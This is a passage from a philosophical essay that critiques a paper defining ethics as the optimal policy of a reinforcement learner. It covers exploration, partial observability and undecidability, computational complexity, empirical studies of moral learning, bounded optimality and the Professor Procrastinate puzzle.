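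Learning from a mentor is closer to how children learn to behave than Q-learning is. But the agent is guaranteed only to reach the mentor's level, and somebody has to choose the mentor. Cohen and colleagues recommend a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. A boy who grows up among raiders has mentors who are very good at raiding, and he would already need some idea of what is wrong with raiding to look for better ones.

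### Would it be right to explore?

The Madrid definition implies that an action is ethical only when the optimal policy selects it. Under that definition, a Q-learner has to act unethically infinitely often to learn ethics. If torture is one of its possible actions, it has to torture people in every situation where it could, even where torture has always turned out badly.

A defender could correctly say that exploring is part of the optimal policy for an agent that doesn't yet know what its actions do, if the state includes the agent's beliefs. This explains why nobody blames a young doctor for being slower than an experienced one. But such an agent explores only while it expects to gain more from the knowledge than it loses by exploring, so it may never find the policy that is actually best. The defender therefore has to give up the claim that agents will learn the objective ethic.

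Even worthwhile knowledge doesn't justify every way of getting it. Researchers test new drugs on people who have agreed to take part, and stop if the harm is too great. In 1947, judges set out the Nuremberg Code for medical experiments in their ruling on doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Hardly anyone thinks that what the doctors learned excused the experiments. Exploration can be ethical when the risks are small or when those who bear them consent. But a learner needs some moral limits before it starts, so it can't learn all of them by exploring.

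### What people can't see

The existence theorem applies only if each state gives the agent enough information to predict the chances of what happens next. The Madrid paper uses a person's perceptions as the states, but perceptions often leave out information needed for that prediction.

Suppose a nurse has to give a patient a blue pill and a red pill in turn. The patient looks the same whichever is due. The right pill earns 1 and makes the other one due, while the wrong pill earns nothing and changes nothing. At γ = 0.9, her possible rules have these values:

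| Rule | If blue is due first | If red is due first |
|---|---|---|
| Always give blue | 1 | 0 |
| Always give red | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin each time | 5 | 5 |
| Check the chart and give the pill that is due | 10 | 10 |

If she can see only the patient's appearance, both fixed rules do terribly and tossing a coin does much better. Randomness helps, unlike in an ordinary MDP, because the same appearance calls for different actions at different times, and a fixed rule can keep choosing the wrong one. With a memory or a chart, she doesn't need the coin. So the paper's conclusion that a fixed mapping from perceptions to actions can be optimal is false in general.

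Computer scientists call such a problem a partially observable MDP. They usually replace the hidden state with the agent's beliefs about it. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after every action and observation. These beliefs have the Markov property, and a discounted problem with finitely many hidden states, actions and observations still has an optimal policy. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the theorem the paper cites for finite MDPs no longer applies, and finding the policy is far harder.

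### No general method

If such a problem has no end date, whether any policy achieves more than a given value is undecidable. This means that no computer program can answer the question correctly in every case, even with a complete description of the problem and unlimited time. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves this for discounted totals, undiscounted totals and long-run averages.

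The result also holds for problems where the aim is to avoid certain states. One such problem is whether any policy gives humanity more than a 90% chance of never going extinct. That question may still be answerable, since a program that fails on some problems could succeed on many others. But when people can't see the whole state of the world, the result conflicts with the Madrid paper's claim that the optimal policy "is computable, that is, can be calculated".

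Discounting makes the result less damaging. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the total, so a program could find a nearly optimal policy by looking 66 steps ahead. Madani and colleagues extend their result to approximate answers only for aims without discounting. Anyone who thinks morality must count all times equally therefore faces a harder problem than someone who discounts, as in the puzzles about infinite futures.

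Looking 66 steps ahead is hardly practical either, because the number of possible histories multiplies at every step. Even when the agent can observe everything, the size of the problem is a serious obstacle. A computer processing a billion combinations of state and action per second would need about three hours for one round of the procedure *T* on the example with 40 features. With 100 features, it would need about 400 trillion years.

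Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) examines the broader question of which moral problems a mind or machine could solve with realistic resources (moral tractability). It draws on results about how hard it is to find the most likely explanation in a network of probabilities, which matters for judging consequences, and about the complexity of modal logics, which philosophers use to state duties.

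Both kinds of difficulty come up in ordinary cases. If a relief worker has 40 crates of different weights and can't fit them all on her truck, she has about a trillion possible loads to consider. If a hospital has hundreds of rules, such as "at least one of these three nurses must work on Friday", it can be just as hard to find out whether anyone could follow them all at once.

Doing fairly well is often much easier than doing best. Suppose each crate would fit on the truck by itself. The relief worker can load crates in order of how many people they help per kilo, stopping when the next one won't fit, or take just the single most useful crate if that would help more people. This takes her a few minutes, and her load will always help at least half as many people as the best possible load would. Where such shortcuts exist, the difficulty of finding the optimum gives us little reason to despair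 of acting well, but it does count against defining acting well as acting optimally.

### How people learn from moral choices

Experiments suggest that people learn from the outcomes of their moral choices, and faster than one would expect from the theorems. In four experiments, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 people a series of 13 realistic dilemmas. In each dilemma, a moral rule supported one option and a simple weighing of costs and benefits supported the other. After each choice, participants read about the outcome. The experimenters randomly assigned each person either to a condition in which the cost-benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly, or to one in which the reverse was true.

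In the first experiment, the share of people who chose the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8% to 68.2% where it worked, and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% where it didn't. People for whom cost-benefit reasoning had worked were also more willing afterwards, when answering other questions, to endorse harming some people for the greater good.

In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that supports conventional research. Those for whom cost-benefit reasoning had worked gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 in the other group, a difference that was only just statistically significant. In a larger third experiment, the effect on donations was not significant across all participants, but it was clear among those who seemed to be learning about general strategies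 and not just whether to act or hold back. In the fourth experiment, the effect appeared among such participants about two hours later, in what they thought was an unrelated study.

Maier and colleagues suggest that everyone might be "a consequentialist learner", including people who insist on following rules whatever happens. According to their models, at least 95% of participants learned from outcomes in some way. But 13 hypothetical choices are limited evidence for this hypothesis. Someone may change their mind about telling a white lie after reading about a few bad results and still refuse to frame an innocent person.

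How people learn is harder to say. Q-learning is "model-free", meaning that it records how well an action has worked but not why. A model-based learner also tracks what leads to what. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, separated the two with a version of the trolley problem that 130 people played 125 times. Participants sent a runaway wagon either towards a reservoir, where it might cause an outbreak of disease, or towards a colleague on a closed track, whom it might kill. In 30% of trials, a computer error sent the wagon the other way.

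If the error leads to a good result, a model-free learner repeats the choice because it worked. A model-based learner becomes less likely to repeat it, because the good result came from the track the learner didn't choose. When the system had worked properly, people repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. After an error, the outcome made almost no difference, as one would expect if the two kinds of learning cancelled each other out. In a computational model, model-based learning had an average weight of 45%.

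Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues found in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* that people rely more on model-free learning when learning to avoid harming others than when learning to avoid harm to themselves. This gives some support to the Madrid paper's account of moral learning by trial and error. However, the effects in the trolley experiment were small, and Tahmasebi and colleagues admit that participants may simply have learned which key to press. Choosing between two options with immediate feedback is also very different from choosing in trillions of situations where the results of an action may take decades to appear.

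None of this is evidence that people are learning moral truths. Maier and colleagues randomly assigned people to settings where either rules or cost-benefit reasoning worked, and the two groups drew opposite lessons from equally good evidence. Each group correctly learned how, in its own setting, to get outcomes that its members *already* considered good, since they used their own evaluations to judge which choices had succeeded.

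Feedback can also teach people arbitrary rules about which behaviour is morally correct. In the experiment described in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, participants taught this way formed a dominant response within 30 trials. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* proposes that people even learn whose welfare to consider from experience, by giving more weight to those whose interests they have benefited from considering. If so, a slave owner could learn from experience to give slaves' welfare no weight.

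Attention also limits what people learn from experience. UC Irvine's announcement of a talk by Lieder, *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), describes evidence that what people learn about distant others depends on whether they attend to how their own past actions affected those others. For example, an importer who never asks who makes his shirts can trade for forty years without learning anything about the factory.

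### A standard that nobody has to calculate

Defenders of optimality can answer much of this by saying that an action is right because it is optimal, and that people can act rightly without working out what is optimal. Utilitarians have long said the same about happiness. A bridge is safe if it can bear the traffic, whether or not anyone who crosses it could do the calculation. Likewise, the patient shopkeeper acts optimally if she follows the rule "give honest weight", even if she doesn't know the Bellman equation.

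Maier and colleagues separate theories from methods in the same way. Someone who thinks only consequences matter may get better consequences by following rules, because people often misjudge the effects of their actions. So we can't infer a person's theory from her method, or refute a theory by showing that it would be a bad method.

This reply defends the claim that an optimal policy is the standard of right action, but not the claim that people can learn it. Chess, for example, has finitely many positions, so each one has at least one best move, but for most positions nobody knows which move that is. We can call a move best without thinking that a player who misses it has done anything wrong. If the same is true of morality, then most of what we do may fall short of the standard, and nobody could tell us when. People would still need another account of what to expect of each other.

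The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a more demanding answer in 1995. Instead of asking for the best policy, they asked for the best *program* that the agent's own machine could run in its environment. An agent that runs it is "bounded optimal". The time that the program spends thinking counts against it, since the world carries on in the meantime:

$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, E)$$

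Here *M* is the machine, *L* with subscript *M* is the set of programs it can run, *E* is the environment, and *V* is the value the agent gets from running program ℓ on *M* in *E*.

Suppose a medic has an hour and many casualties. A full assessment takes 20 minutes per patient and saves nine in ten. A quick check takes 5 minutes and saves six in ten. She saves 2.7 people on average with full assessments and 7.2 with quick checks. If no other method she can use would save more, the quick check is bounded optimal, although she would save more if she could make full assessments instantly.

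This standard requires only what an agent's machine can do. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so there is always a best one for a given environment and starting point. But finding the best program may be even harder than finding a good action, and Russell and Subramanian meant the standard mainly as a target for designers. The best program also depends on the machine, so an ethics of this kind would be relative to people's abilities as well as their rewards. Two people with the same values and circumstances could have different bounded-optimal programs because one has a better memory.

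The idea that people's limits shape their methods also doesn't determine which reward to pursue, so people can accept it and still disagree about what the methods are for. *Resource rational contractualism* applies a similar idea to a different ideal, the agreements that people would reach if they had time to negotiate everything. On that view, moral rules and reasoning about consequences are both ways to approximate those agreements with limited time and effort.

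### Professor Procrastinate

Some people know exactly what would be best and still won't do it. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. He is the best person for the job and is perfectly able to do it, but if he accepts he will keep putting it off and never write the review. Suppose the results are worth:

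| What he does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines, so that somebody else writes it | 5 |
| Accepts and never writes it | −10 |

Possibilists say that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. Actualists say that he ought to decline, because accepting would actually lead to a worse outcome than declining.

The optimal policy is to accept and then write the review. The Bellman equation gives accepting a value of 10 (ignoring discounting) because it assumes the reviewer will act optimally afterwards. Q-learning makes the same assumption. Once he has tried writing a few reviews, its estimate for accepting rises towards 10, even if he hardly ever writes another.

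In the policy gradient theorem, the value of accepting depends on how he actually behaves. If he writes the review with probability *w*, accepting is worth 10*w* − 10(1 − *w*), or 20*w* − 10, which is more than 5 only if *w* is above ¾. Below that, the method makes him more likely to decline. It also makes him more likely to write when he does accept, but this improvement slows as he accepts less often and gets less practice. The two theorems that Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho rely on can therefore lead to opposite recommendations about the same invitation.

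Saying that optimality is a standard and not a decision procedure doesn't help much. That reply was designed for people who can't work out what is best, and Procrastinate already knows. If the standard is the optimal policy, then accepting a review is right, but the procedure that gives the best results for a man like him is to turn reviews down. By following it, he would do the wrong thing every time, even though he knows all the facts.

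Under bounded optimality, whether he should accept depends on why he wouldn't write. If severe depression makes writing impossible, "accept and write" isn't a program he can run, so he should decline. If he is merely lazy, he can run it, and it is the best one available, so he should accept. But it is often unclear whether somebody can't do something or just won't. There may also be a better program, such as accepting and giving a colleague £500 that she keeps unless he delivers within a month. If that would make him write, it is probably his best choice.

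If no such arrangement would work, he should decline. The editor needs a review, and a man who knows he won't write one shouldn't promise it. But declining doesn't excuse him, because he could have accepted and written the review, which would have been better.

Simple actualism goes wrong by treating a person's own future misconduct like any other fact to plan around. If a kidnapper will kill two hostages tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualism implies that he ought to kill one today. But he ought not to kill anybody, though if he is going to kill, he should kill one rather than two. Procrastinate's obligations have the same form. He ought to accept and write the review, and if he isn't going to write it, he ought to decline.

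As with the burglar, this advice depends on ranking the policies below the best one. Under the Madrid definition, declining is no more ethical than accepting and writing nothing, although declining is better by 15.
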